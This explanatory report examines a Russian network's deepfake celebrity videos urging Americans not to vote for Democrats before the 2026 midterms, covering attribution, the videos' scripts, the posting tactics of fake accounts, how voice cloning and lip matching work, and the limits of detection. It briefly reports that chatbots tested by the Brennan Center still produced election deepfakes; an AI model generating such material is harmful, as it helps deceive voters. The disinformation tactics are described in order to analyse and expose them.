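# The fake celebrity videos against Democrats before the 2026 US midterms

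## What happened, and what do the names in the reports mean?

In early September 2026, two months before the US midterm elections, short fake videos began to appear on the social network X in which famous American actors and musicians seemed to attack the Democratic Party and urge people not to vote for it. Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher were among those impersonated, according to a Bloomberg investigation excerpted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The anonymous research group Antibot4Navalny flagged the videos and traced them to Matryoshka, a Russian network of fake accounts that had spent three years passing off invented stories as the work of Western news organisations. In October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, told the news site Politico that a classified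 US intelligence report described a Russian online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress.

News coverage often conflates these celebrity videos with other material. Scores of candidate smears, which are separate fake clips accusing individual politicians of crimes or misconduct, also circulated before the vote. The classified report concerns Russian disinformation about candidates and about the elections as a whole. Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others. For example, the view count of a smear against a Senate candidate does not show how many people saw the fake Julia Roberts video.

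### The vote on 3 November

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. All 435 seats in the House of Representatives were on the 2026 ballot. *俄羅斯AI假影片干預美國期中選舉！* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, also lists 35 Senate contests and 36 governorships. President Donald Trump's Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress going into the election. If they lost either chamber, Democrats could block his bills there and run its committees, which can summon witnesses and demand documents.

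Polls in mid-September gave the Democrats a strong chance of taking the House, while the Senate races were closer, according to *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), an article by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet that publishes from exile. By then, Trump had promised every adult American $5,000 if his party kept both chambers. The fake celebrities in the videos told viewers to reject Democrats for both the House and the Senate.

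### Deepfakes, bots, attribution and influence

A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes the celebrity videos as real footage of the performers with manipulated sound.

A bot is a social media account that software operates, and a bot network is a set of such accounts under common control. Researchers also use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and means a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. This is a safer term for Matryoshka than "bot network" because it doesn't specify whether software or people operate the accounts, and investigators have disagreed about that.

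Attribution is the judgement about who is behind an operation, together with the evidence for it. It comes in stages, and the evidence can be strong for one stage and weak for the next. Antibot4Navalny gave The Insider's journalists links to the original posts, which the journalists took as confirmation that the accounts belonged to Matryoshka. That establishes, at most, which network posted the clips. It would take separate evidence to show whether people in Russia run the network and whether they work for the Russian state.

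The words "influence" and "interference" are more confusing, because people use "interference" for nearly everything. In stricter usage, influence is an attempt to sway voters' opinions, and interference is tampering with voting systems or vote counts. The US security company Recorded Future defines "malign influence" as an open or secret effort by a government, on its behalf or with its substantial support, to shape another country's policies, elections or public opinion. The celebrity videos fit this definition. *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), by Meduza, another Russian outlet in exile, calls the Russian campaign "interference" but also reports that US intelligence agencies had found no proven attempt to hack the election system or campaign networks.

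French officials define interference differently. Their term *ingérence numérique étrangère* (foreign digital interference) applies when a foreign actor is directly or indirectly involved in spreading plainly false or misleading content by artificial or automated means, and this harms the nation's fundamental interests. The definition doesn't require tampering with ballots, so a French finding of "interference" by Matryoshka means that it spread propaganda.

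### Matryoshka before the midterms

*Matryoshka* is the Russian word for the wooden dolls that nest one inside another. Antibot4Navalny gave the network this name, and the French news agency AFP brought the network to wider attention in January 2024, in a report that the Kyiv Post carried. *Matriochka* (2024), a technical report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign manipulation online, dates the first known post to 5 September 2023. In that post, an account shared a counterfeit Fox News report and asked media outlets to check it. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, puts the start in August 2023.

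CheckFirst named the network Operation Overload, and Microsoft tracks it as Storm-1679. Both names refer to the same network, according to Recorded Future's *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), the Clemson University study *Operation Overload* by Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026), and *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London. Storm-1516 is a different Russian operation. Microsoft gives "Storm" numbers to groups whose identity it has not yet established, so a shared prefix does not mean that two groups are related.

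VIGINUM found that the network, in its early form, worked in two steps. Two or three accounts, the "seeders", posted a fake on X within minutes of one another. About 30 to 45 minutes later, two or three other accounts, the "quoters", began replying to news organisations, fact-checkers and public figures with the seeders' posts, asking them to verify the story. The quoters continued for several hours, replying every 45 seconds on average, and each round reached 50 to 150 targets. VIGINUM counted at least 90 such rounds by June 2024.

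The accounts then swapped roles, which is where the image of the dolls fits best. AFP followed one that used the name "Kathe". On 4 December 2023 it asked the French channel BFMTV to check what looked like a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle about a Ukrainian artist who had "sawed down the Eiffel Tower". Within hours it had asked dozens of other French media the same thing. It posted nothing for two weeks, then shared a picture of graffiti, supposedly from Los Angeles, that showed the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky as a beggar. This time a different account asked journalists whether the picture was real.

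It is unclear whether "Kathe" was a bot. AFP treated posting as often as once a minute as a sign of false behaviour. VIGINUM saw a similar rate but thought people were probably running the accounts by hand, because its analysts had found mistakes that software would be unlikely to make. One quoter pasted in text meant for another, and some tagged the wrong organisation or a stranger with a similar name. Recorded Future, writing four months later, described automated networks. VIGINUM and Recorded Future may each be right for their own period, as the operators changed methods often. The operators also seem to have acquired existing accounts. AFP found mostly dormant accounts that someone had hijacked, and VIGINUM found signs that many came from a company that sells X accounts.

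The network's operators also copied the colours, typefaces and layout of known news organisations and put them over stock footage, or forged screenshots of articles and official documents. In 2023 and 2024, the organisations they impersonated in France alone included *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro*, *Libération*, BFMTV and the domestic intelligence service. Viewers scrolling past see a familiar brand and have little reason to check the account name. The celebrity videos use the CNN logo in the same way.

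The operators' aims are less clear. VIGINUM judged that they mainly wanted to discredit fact-checkers and the media, and that finding an audience came second. One fake, which the operators pushed to 162 accounts in April 2024, had drawn only 720 views eight days later. Recorded Future agreed that journalists were the primary target, since false leads take up their time and a published debunking brings the story to people who would not otherwise have seen it. CheckFirst counted 250 fact-checking articles that mentioned the network's fakes. Recorded Future also thought the operators were trying to reach the general public directly. That aim is much easier to see in 2026, though 黃 reports that they still tag news organisations and send fact-checkers bulk email.

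The network had also targeted an American election before. Recorded Future reported that it turned towards the presidential race from August 2024, with at least four times as many hostile items about Kamala Harris as about Trump. On 4 and 5 November that year, the day before the election and election day, videos alleging voter fraud appeared on X, one of them with a possibly AI-generated recording of the FBI director, Christopher Wray. DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024), from a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, found that the videos closely resembled the network's earlier posts, which does not prove that the network made them.

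The network moved gradually from stealing logos to impersonating people. By the time Michigan Public published *This is what Russian propaganda looks like in 2024* (2024), the network had already produced a phony documentary with an AI imitation of Tom Cruise's voice. In early 2025 the operators expanded to Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, where Fecher and colleagues watched them set up accounts in the names of moderately known people, from political candidates to university staff, who had not yet joined the site. Around that year's federal election in Germany, those accounts promoted the German right. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Stolen voices* (2025) showed that by May 2025 the operators were also manipulating audio and images to impersonate experts.

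In the summer of 2026 the network was active in Europe. Lautman describes fake French news reports about the presidential candidate Gabriel Attal, and videos carrying the logos of AFP, Euronews and *Der Spiegel* that linked Swedish politicians to paedophiles and claimed Sweden's September election was rigged. In Germany the operators attacked politicians ahead of September's regional elections, and then a German-Ukrainian drone programme. One fake accused Chancellor Friedrich Merz of stealing €700 million meant for Ukraine.

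### Antibot4Navalny, or Bot Blocker

Much of what outsiders know about Matryoshka began with Antibot4Navalny, a collective whose members are anonymous. VIGINUM says the collective is Russian and has tracked both Russian and Ukrainian bots since 2018. The group is named after Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in February 2024, and it sympathizes with the opposition.

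"Bot Blocker" and Antibot4Navalny are the same project, so they are not independent sources. Meduza credits Bot Blocker with the warning about the celebrity videos and links to the Russian version of The Insider's article, which names the researchers as Antibot4Navalny.

The September coverage relied heavily on Antibot4Navalny, which deserves some caution because it is anonymous and has a political side. But its earlier work has held up where others checked it. The New Arab's *Pro-Russian disinfo campaign targets TNA sister publication* independently verified the group's figures on how often Matryoshka accounts had pestered Misbar, a fact-checking site. AFP used its information to identify scores more accounts, and the Clemson team had its help with the Bluesky study. The network's operators have noticed the group too, and VIGINUM lists its account among those that received their bogus requests.

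### Timeline

- **Early September 2026:** the first celebrity videos appear on X, by Bloomberg's dating.
- **11 and 12 September:** Matryoshka accounts publish at least eight posts with two celebrity videos each, the 16 clips that The Insider described.
- **By 12 September:** the cable news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, has reported on the campaign. Greenfield (2026), in *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, was already attacking its story that day. The reporter was Brandy Zadrozny, according to Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*.
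- **14 September:** The Insider publishes its article.
- **16 October:** Bloomberg publishes its investigation.
- **21 October:** Politico publishes the statements by Warner and Himes.
- **3 November:** election day.

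## Which celebrities were impersonated, and what were they made to say?

None of the celebrities in the videos said what viewers hear, and the accusations against Democrats are fabricated. Journalists and fact-checkers have named 18 people whose faces appear in the clips. The Insider named nine in its report on the 16 videos of 11 and 12 September, and Bloomberg, as quoted by Political Wire, added Robert De Niro and Cher. The other seven come from two articles by Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site. *Fact Check* (2026) examines a post with fake videos of Eric Braeden, Annie Potts and Patrick Fabian, and Leonardo DiCaprio also appears in Braeden's clip. A companion article examines fake videos of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris and Sean Astin.

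| Performer | Known for | When the clip appeared | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyson Hannigan | *How I Met Your Mother* | 11–12 September | The Insider |
| Eric Roberts | *Runaway Train* | 11–12 September | The Insider |
| Jeri Ryan | *Star Trek: Voyager* | 11–12 September | The Insider |
| Ed Begley Jr. | *St. Elsewhere* | 11–12 September | The Insider |
| Sarah Jessica Parker | *Sex and the City* | 11–12 September | The Insider |
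| Lea Thompson | *Back to the Future* | 11–12 September | The Insider |
| Melora Hardin | *The Office* | 11–12 September | The Insider |
| Christopher Lloyd | *Back to the Future* | 11–12 September | The Insider |
| Julia Roberts | *Pretty Woman* | 11–12 September | The Insider; Bloomberg |
| Robert De Niro | *Taxi Driver* | By 16 October | Bloomberg |
| Cher | Singer and actress | By 16 October | Bloomberg |
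| Eric Braeden | *The Young and the Restless* | 18 September | Lead Stories |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | *Titanic* | 18 September | Lead Stories |
| Annie Potts | *Ghostbusters* | 18 September | Lead Stories |
| Patrick Fabian | *Better Call Saul* | 18 September | Lead Stories |
| Alyssa Milano | *Charmed* | 18 September | Lead Stories |
| Rachael Harris | *Lucifer* | 18 September | Lead Stories |
| Sean Astin | *The Lord of the Rings* | 18 September | Lead Stories |

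The list is incomplete because The Insider gave nine names for 16 videos and added that there were "multiple others". Jamie Lee Curtis may be one of them. *U.S. Intelligence Warns of Russian Disinformation Campaign Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections* (Torres, 2026) lists her among its keywords, next to "Hollywood Celebrity Impersonation", but a keyword alone is not enough evidence to include her in the table.

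It is also unclear when the De Niro and Cher clips appeared. Meduza says both were in Antibot4Navalny's first warning, but it cites an article in The Insider that mentions neither clip. Bloomberg says only that the series as a whole began in early September.

Early coverage suggests that the De Niro and Cher clips came later than the first 16. Greenfield, attacking MS NOW's story on 12 September, complained that the actors other than Julia Roberts and Sarah Jessica Parker were rather obscure, which would be an odd description of a group that included De Niro and Cher. Lautman and Shalev, writing on 16 and 17 September, both singled out the same five names, which did not include either of them. (Shalev quotes Lautman, so this is closer to one piece of evidence than two.) A journalist who knew of a fake De Niro video would probably have led with it. The two clips could still be among the unnamed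 ones in the first 16, but they seem more likely to date from between mid-September and mid-October.

### How many videos were there?

The figure of 16 comes from the first days of the campaign, and later articles repeated it. The Insider's *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026), the Russian original of its report, came out on the evening of 12 September and dated all 16 to the previous two days. Lautman gave the same number for "the past few weeks".

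The six videos that Lead Stories examined date from 18 September and carry a different news logo, so they are additional to the first batch. That makes at least 22 celebrity videos, or 24 if the De Niro and Cher clips are also separate from that batch. This count excludes the candidate smears.

The link to Matryoshka is less direct for the six later videos than for the first 16, for which Antibot4Navalny gave The Insider the original posts. The later videos have the same hashtag and the same appeal to voters, again under a news organisation's logo. The two posts containing them went up about eleven minutes apart, according to the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs, which fits the network's earlier pattern of posting almost simultaneously. But someone else could have copied the public hashtag and the format.

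One fake picture of De Niro from the same month has a different origin. It shows him in a "Trump Is My President" T-shirt and appeared on Trump's account on Truth Social, the social network that Trump's media company owns. Lead Stories reported on 7 September that the picture was AI-generated.

### The script and the accusations

Most of the first 16 videos follow one formula, according to The Insider. The speaker claims to have "learned something" about the Democrats so disturbing that voting for them is no longer possible, which implies that the speaker used to do so. Every video ends with a request to share the clip and not to support the party's candidates.

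The gravest accusation is child abuse. The speakers call Democrats "pedophiles" and "criminals" and, according to The Insider, claim that the party uses children for its own purposes. They also accuse Democrats of corruption, backing "the Zelensky regime", promoting hormone therapy and popularising the "rejection of family and faith". Lautman's summary adds immigration and lists "transgender issues" where The Insider lists hormone therapy, a treatment that some transgender people take to change their bodies.

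Lautman argues that the operators chose subjects that already divided Americans, so that some Americans would repeat the claims without knowing their source. The child abuse accusation fits this explanation, because part of the audience had heard similar claims before. Believers in the conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon had accused leading Democrats of child abuse since 2016 and 2017 respectively.

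The operators had also been using much of this material in Europe. In late August, The Insider reported on Matryoshka fakes that falsely accused Sweden's prime minister and a French presidential candidate of buying children from paedophiles. The fake about Merz shows that the corruption theme was not new either. For the American scripts, the operators may therefore have relied less on a close study of American voters than on a stock of accusations they could use against any politician they disliked.

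The exact wording of the clips is uncertain. The Insider published in Russian first and in English two days later, and most of the phrases it quotes are the same in both languages, so some of the English quotations may have been translated back from Russian. This matters for "the Zelensky regime", a term Russian officials and state media tend to use for Ukraine's government. The phrase is a small clue to who wrote the script, but only if it was spoken in the clip and not introduced in translation.

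### The logos and hashtags

All of the first 16 videos carried the CNN logo, in the top left corner according to Greenfield. The logo gave the clips a familiar brand, but CNN may also have been chosen for political reasons. The Russian text of The Insider's article says that CNN is traditionally considered pro-Democratic. Viewers who see it that way might find an attack on Democrats more believable from CNN than from a conservative channel such as Fox News, because it would look like an admission.

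By 18 September the clips carried the logo of *The New York Times* in the corner instead of CNN's. The operators may have switched because MS NOW had exposed the CNN-branded clips about a week earlier, but Matryoshka has always rotated the organisations it imitates.

The posts used the hashtags #midterms2026, a neutral label that helps people searching for election news find them, and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, the name of the supposed campaign. Bloomberg reports that some of the fake celebrities urged people to join the campaign.

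### The invented claim about Roy Cooper

Some of the first 16 clips also attacked individual candidates. The Insider's example is a clip about Roy Cooper, a Democrat and former governor of North Carolina who was running for the US Senate in that state. The clip falsely claims Cooper said that if Americans want cheap groceries, the country should let in another 12 to 15 million immigrants. The Russian version of the article shortens this, saying only that Cooper wants to bring in 15 million more migrants.

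The fabrication starts from an argument Americans hear in real debates, that a shortage of immigrant workers can raise food prices because farms and meat plants employ many of them. The operators added a figure of twelve million people, more than the population of North Carolina, and turned the argument into an ultimatum. Viewers who resent both high prices and immigration can blame one man for wanting to trade one for the other.

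The clip attributes an unpopular policy to Cooper and uses a trusted celebrity's likeness to report it. Unlike the candidate smears, it doesn't accuse him of a crime or use a forged document or false witness.

Shalev reports that the clips also mention Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, and James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, but doesn't describe what the fake celebrities said about them. Researchers attribute a separate October smear against Talarico to Storm-1516.

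### A campaign with a fictional leader

The videos of 18 September portrayed the hashtag campaign as having celebrity members and a leader, Leonardo DiCaprio. One opens with real footage of the actor Eric Braeden sitting in a car, in a black shirt and glasses, with the *New York Times* logo in the upper right corner. A voice that sounds like Braeden's announces that he is joining "Leonardo DiCaprio's All Democrats Are Criminals campaign". The clip also shows DiCaprio, in a brown shirt in front of a wall and drapes, and includes added footage of politicians.

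Lead Stories matched the pictures of Braeden to a video on Cameo, a website where celebrities sell personalised messages, and those of DiCaprio to an MTV interview from July 2019. Braeden says nothing about the campaign in the Cameo video, and his publicist called the claim false.

The picture of DiCaprio has a CNN logo on it, even though Braeden's video supposedly comes from *The New York Times*. The operators may have taken the picture from a CNN-branded video of DiCaprio they had already made, in which case he could be one of the unnamed celebrities in the first batch. This is a guess, but it would explain why the fake Braeden mentions DiCaprio's campaign as if viewers had already heard of it.

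In a more elaborate clip, a voice like Rachael Harris's says that she is working on a Netflix project called "The Party of Sodom", about dark conspiracy theories involving Democrats, and that the project supports the campaign. Lead Stories searched the Internet Movie Database and found no such title. In the Book of Genesis, God destroys Sodom for its wickedness, so the title repeats the religious accusation from the earlier clips. It was also easier for sceptical viewers to check than the vaguer "learned something" script.

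The captions differed too. One was written as a news report that celebrities were urging people to join, and the other as a post by a new convert, with the words "I'm joining the stars". Real campaigns grow in much the same way, with a famous supporter, then others who follow, then an ordinary person who decides to take part, but here all of the supporters were fake.

### Did the fake celebrities tell people to vote Republican?

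Reports differ on what the speakers asked viewers to do. In MS NOW's summary, which Greenfield quotes, Hollywood actors tell voters to abandon the Democratic Party "and vote Republican". In The Insider's account, they ask people not to vote for Democrats. Shalev writes that Sarah Jessica Parker "tells Democrats not to vote in November", which would be a call to stay at home.

The Insider's version is correct on the available evidence. It describes the ending of all 16 clips the same way, in both languages. The captions that Lead Stories copied from the 18 September posts are even stronger evidence because the operators wrote them. Both captions contain the phrase "not to vote for Democrats in November", and neither mentions Republicans.

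Greenfield also objected that none of the videos seemed to promote voting for Republicans. Greenfield had a motive to say so, as a columnist trying to belittle the story, but the captions and The Insider's descriptions support the objection. MS NOW's contrary claim may be an inference about whom the clips would help. One of the unnamed clips could also explicitly ask people to vote Republican, though it would be an exception.

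Shalev's version looks like a mistake. The article relies partly on Lautman, who wrote that the celebrities were "telling people not to vote for Democrats". Dropping "for" and moving "Democrats" earlier would turn this into a call not to vote at all.

Asking people not to vote for Democrats may affect a race less than asking them to vote Republican. If 1,000 people who would have voted for a Democrat stay home, the Democrat's margin over the Republican shrinks by 1,000 votes. If they vote Republican instead, it shrinks by 2,000. People can follow a request not to vote for Democrats by doing either, or by voting for a minor party. That request is also more believable coming from a famous liberal, for whom giving up on the Democrats is a smaller step than endorsing Trump's party.

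### Why these actors?

Nobody outside the operation knows how the operators chose the celebrities, so any explanation is conjecture. The most obvious one is the celebrities' politics. A story about losing faith in the Democrats is most convincing when the audience believes the speaker used to support them. De Niro is among Trump's best-known critics in Hollywood, and Alyssa Milano has campaigned for Democrats for years. *Trump Posts AI Video of Him Curing Robert De Niro, Rosie O'Donnell* (Knapp, 2026) reports that in July Trump posted an AI video in which he cured celebrities of "Trump derangement syndrome", a mocking name for hostility to him. The patients included De Niro and Julia Roberts, so anyone looking for famous opponents of Trump that summer could have found both names there.

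Politics doesn't explain the rest of the list very well. Few viewers would know how Melora Hardin or Patrick Fabian votes, so a supposed conversion would mean little to them. Greenfield's complaint about obscure actors is unfair to some of them, but the selection does need explaining, because an operator who wanted only fame or only political weight would have chosen differently.

The operators may simply have chosen people whose footage was easy to get. All six actors who speak in the 18 September videos have Cameo accounts, and the footage came from there. Cameo messages suit this purpose well because they show one person talking directly to the viewer in an informal setting, as a personal political appeal might. The site also has many actors from well-loved older films and series, who are recognisable but not among the biggest stars.

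Russian propagandists had used the site before. The Record's *Russia doctors custom videos by US actors to create anti-Ukraine propaganda* describes a 2023 campaign in which American actors, apparently in response to paid requests, recorded messages urging someone called "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse. A Russia-aligned group then altered the recordings to make them seem meant for Volodymyr Zelensky. Microsoft found seven such videos. The group behind them may not have been Matryoshka.

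The availability of footage can't explain every choice either. The makers took their footage of DiCaprio from a television interview, so they were willing to look elsewhere for a bigger star. They may have used a few very famous people to attract attention and chosen the other actors because their footage was easy to get.

Whoever chose the performers may also have wanted to reach older Americans, who vote in midterm elections at higher rates than younger ones. Many of the performers made their names between the 1980s and the 2000s, and a focus on older voters could explain why the list includes Christopher Lloyd rather than a current pop star. But the same list could result from browsing Cameo for familiar faces without considering the audience's age.

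## How were the videos made?

The makers of the celebrity videos took real footage of a performer, changed what viewers hear or read, and put a news organisation's logo over the picture. Lautman describes the first 16 clips this way, and Shalev adds that the operators cloned Sarah Jessica Parker's voice, which means they used recordings of it to generate new speech. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) calls the clips "AI-manipulated", and the Austrian news agency APA's fact-check *Verfälschte Kurzvideos kursieren vor US-Midterms* (2026) uses similar terms. Meduza calls them "AI-generated", which is misleading if it suggests that software created the pictures from nothing.

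Lead Stories traced the footage in the 18 September clips, most of it to Cameo. The Insider, Lautman and the research company Graphika don't say where the makers got the footage for the first 16 clips.

### Altered voices or added text?

It is less clear what the makers did to the sound. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, published on 21 September, describes authentic footage of Parker and Julia Roberts with "added overlaid text" that linked them to the hashtag campaign, but doesn't mention cloned voices. Torres, retelling a *New York Times* report, describes a clip in which subtitles made Jamie Lee Curtis seem to criticise Democratic policies on transgender rights. That description is better evidence than a keyword. Including Curtis brings the number of named performers to 19.

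The difference matters because anyone can add false text with ordinary editing software. A clip that shows Roberts saying something harmless above an invented caption is fake without being a deepfake.

The evidence for altered speech is strongest for the 18 September clips, because Lead Stories could compare the fake Braeden's words with the original Cameo video. For the first 16 clips, Lautman and Shalev both say the operators changed the audio, but neither explains how they know, and Shalev draws on Lautman. The Insider writes that the celebrities "purportedly claim" to have learned something about Democrats, which suggests speech but could also describe a subtitled clip. Graphika may have been describing text on clips that also had altered sound. The operators probably used both altered audio and added text.

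None of these investigators seems to have published a forensic analysis of the sound for traces of synthesis and of individual frames for traces of editing. Antibot4Navalny focused on the accounts, Lead Stories on the source footage, and Graphika on the posts and how they spread. Shalev writes that Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, "took it apart", but Linvill's comments to NPR concern the tactics of Russian operations, not the sound or picture in these clips. Part of a forensic analysis would be fairly easy, because an analyst could compare a fake with its Cameo original frame by frame to see whether anyone had redrawn the mouth.

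### How voice cloning and lip matching work

Developers first train a voice-cloning model on recordings of thousands of people, so that it learns how written words correspond to sounds and how voices differ. The user then supplies a recording of the person they want to imitate, which the software condenses into a list of numbers representing the voice's pitch, tone, accent and other characteristics. When the user types a script, the software generates speech with those characteristics. A few seconds of audio can be enough for a recognisable imitation, though a longer and cleaner recording usually gives a better one. Actors are easy to imitate because hours of their speech are available in films and interviews.

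Some systems work from a person reading the lines aloud instead of a typed script. The software replaces the reader's voice with the target's but keeps the timing and emphasis, so the result can sound less flat.

Lip-matching software then redraws the area around the mouth in each frame of the original video so that the lips match the new speech. The eyes, hands, clothes and room are still real, so viewers who look for an artificial face will find very little that is artificial.

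The makers can also leave the mouth unaltered and avoid showing it while the fake voice plays. *Deepfake celebrity videos used to pressure Europe over Ukraine* (Paternoster and Schumann, 2026) describes a clip from February 2026 that opens with real footage of the actress Gabriella Pizzolo, which fact-checkers at the broadcaster Euronews traced to Cameo. The clip then switches to images of the war in Ukraine while a manipulated voiceover accuses European leaders of committing tax fraud to support Kyiv. Because viewers first see Pizzolo speak, they may assume the voiceover is hers too. This method requires only a few seconds of real footage and no lip matching. The fake Braeden video may work the same way, since it also opens with real footage and includes added pictures of politicians.

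### The network's move to AI

The February clip was part of a campaign called #HollywoodagainstZelenskyy, in which American actors seemed to demand that Ukraine accept peace on Russia's terms. A Ukrainian government centre that counters disinformation said AI had generated the videos, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026), but the Pizzolo clip shows that this was not wholly true. Antibot4Navalny thought the tactics resembled Matryoshka's, though as far as the group knew, Matryoshka had never before used a hashtag to spread its videos or tried to create a real event, here a "flash mob" on Hollywood Boulevard. If the group was right, the September campaign against Democrats reused a format its operators had tried seven months earlier, with Hollywood actors, Cameo footage and an invented movement for viewers to join.

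The operators had been working towards this since at least October 2024, when Recorded Future described their use of AI voiceovers and imagery as "exploratory". In the election-fraud videos that DFRLab examined a month later, a narrator with a stiff, artificial-sounding voice blamed "miscreants" for spoiling more than 1,200 ballots. By May 2025, the network typically combined real images with AI-generated voiceovers, according to *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025).

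In a joint report in June 2025, CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a nonprofit that investigates online manipulation, counted 230 separate pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 in the eight months to May 2025. The monthly average rose from about 19 to about 73. The operators made most of the newer material with the help of AI, but AI may not explain the whole increase, because the second period included an American presidential election and a German federal one, which gave them more reason to produce content.

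One fake from that period closely resembles the celebrity videos. The magazine *Wired* reported that the operators took footage of Isabelle Bourdon, a lecturer at the University of Montpellier, discussing a prize she had won. They cloned her voice so that she seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD. So by 2026 the operators already knew how to put new words over real footage, and the main change was that they used more famous people.

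Other Russian fakes had used celebrities. In the 2023 Cameo campaign against Zelensky, the actors had spoken most of the words themselves, so the makers only had to change the context. The fake documentary with Tom Cruise's voice needed AI to imitate him. The US broadcaster VOA reported on a staged video of ballot counting that experts traced to Russia. The video's makers may have used a deepfake to imitate the singer of the Russian band Little Big.

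In 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford predicted that AI would make influence campaigns larger, more credible and more persuasive. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed Operation Overload and other campaigns in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, and found that AI had increased their speed and scale, but their quality had stayed low. The celebrity videos partly fit that finding. Sixteen clips appeared in two days, most of them built on one formula. But because they used real footage, they avoided a common weakness, an artificial presenter with a stiff face and lips out of sync with the words.

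### Can viewers or software spot the fakes?

A cloned voice may have an unusually even rhythm, breathe in the wrong places or stress a name oddly. The background noise may change where the real recording ends. If someone has redrawn the mouth, the teeth can blur, the edge of the jaw can flicker, and the lips may not close on sounds such as "p", "b" and "m". The campaign's operators also made mistakes unrelated to AI, such as the mismatched news logos in the Braeden clip.

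The technical signs of a fake are becoming less reliable. Most come from weaknesses in particular software, which developers fix in later versions. Social networks also compress uploaded videos, which removes fine detail and can blur the teeth in genuine clips too. Viewers can't check the lip movements when a video cuts away from the speaker. The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026), an AFP report on AI-made pro-Trump influencers, describes such content as "increasingly difficult to detect".

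Listeners are poor at detecting cloned voices even when they know that some of the voices they hear are fake. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). When participants compared a real voice with its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The voices belonged to strangers, so people who know Julia Roberts's voice well might do better. But someone scrolling through X, unlike the participants, has no particular reason to listen for a fake.

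Software also has trouble detecting fakes. In 2025, Chandra and colleagues published *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test built from material that had circulated online the year before, including 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio. On a standard measure of how well a program separates real material from fake, freely available detectors scored 50% lower for video and 48% lower for audio than on earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of trained forensic analysts. Clips like Pizzolo's pose a further problem, because a program that examined only the picture could correctly conclude that her face was genuine.

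Chatbots aren't a good way to check whether a clip is fake. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular ones between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. They did consistently dispute election conspiracy theories, so a voter might get a better answer by asking a chatbot whether a claim is true than by asking whether the clip is genuine.

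Some AI companies label files with a watermark or a record of how the file was made, but Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* cites a finding by NIST, a US government standards institute, that this information often disappears as files move between platforms.

Fact-checkers have had more success looking for the original footage. Lead Stories and Euronews could show what the makers had taken from Cameo without judging whether a voice sounded artificial. This method will still work if fake voices become indistinguishable from real ones, but it is slow and only works if the original is public and someone finds it.

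### Could anyone with a home computer have made them?

Greenfield argued that the clips might be Russian but "could just as easily have come out of some teenager's overpowered gaming PC". Making them would have taken few resources. The footage was on public websites, voice cloning is widely available, and copying a news logo takes minutes. Even a powerful computer is unnecessary, because many voice-cloning services run online. The method isn't unique to Russia either. One of the campaigns that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed was pro-Indian and also impersonated celebrities.

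The technique is weak evidence of who made the videos. NPR quotes Linvill as saying that Storm-1516, the other Russian operation, characteristically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. The celebrity videos do roughly the reverse, keeping the performer's real face and changing the words. This is only a small reason to doubt *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026), which links videos with the #AllDemocratsAreCriminals hashtag to Storm-1516, since either group could quickly adopt the other's method.

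A forensic analysis would probably not show who made the videos. It might identify the software, but many other people would have it too. It could be more useful for linking the clips to one another, for instance by showing that they share a logo file or editing template.

Greenfield is wrong to say "just as easily", because the fact that many people could have made the clips doesn't make them all equally likely to have done so. Greenfield's teenager would also have needed to get the clips posted by accounts that Antibot4Navalny linked to Matryoshka. The case against the network therefore depends mainly on who posted the videos. Even if that case is sound, the network's operators may not have made the clips themselves, since Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe influence campaigns that outsource such work.

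## Where did the videos spread, and how many people saw them?

Every celebrity video that journalists and fact-checkers have traced to a particular post appeared on X. The Insider counted at least eight posts there on 11 and 12 September, each with two videos. Lead Stories examined two posts from 18 September, one with three more videos, of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris and Sean Astin, and another with the fake Eric Braeden video. Posts by the same network showed up to 200,000 views within an hour, but bots probably generated most of those views. A single post seems to have reached far fewer real people, perhaps a few thousand.

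### Did the clips appear outside X?

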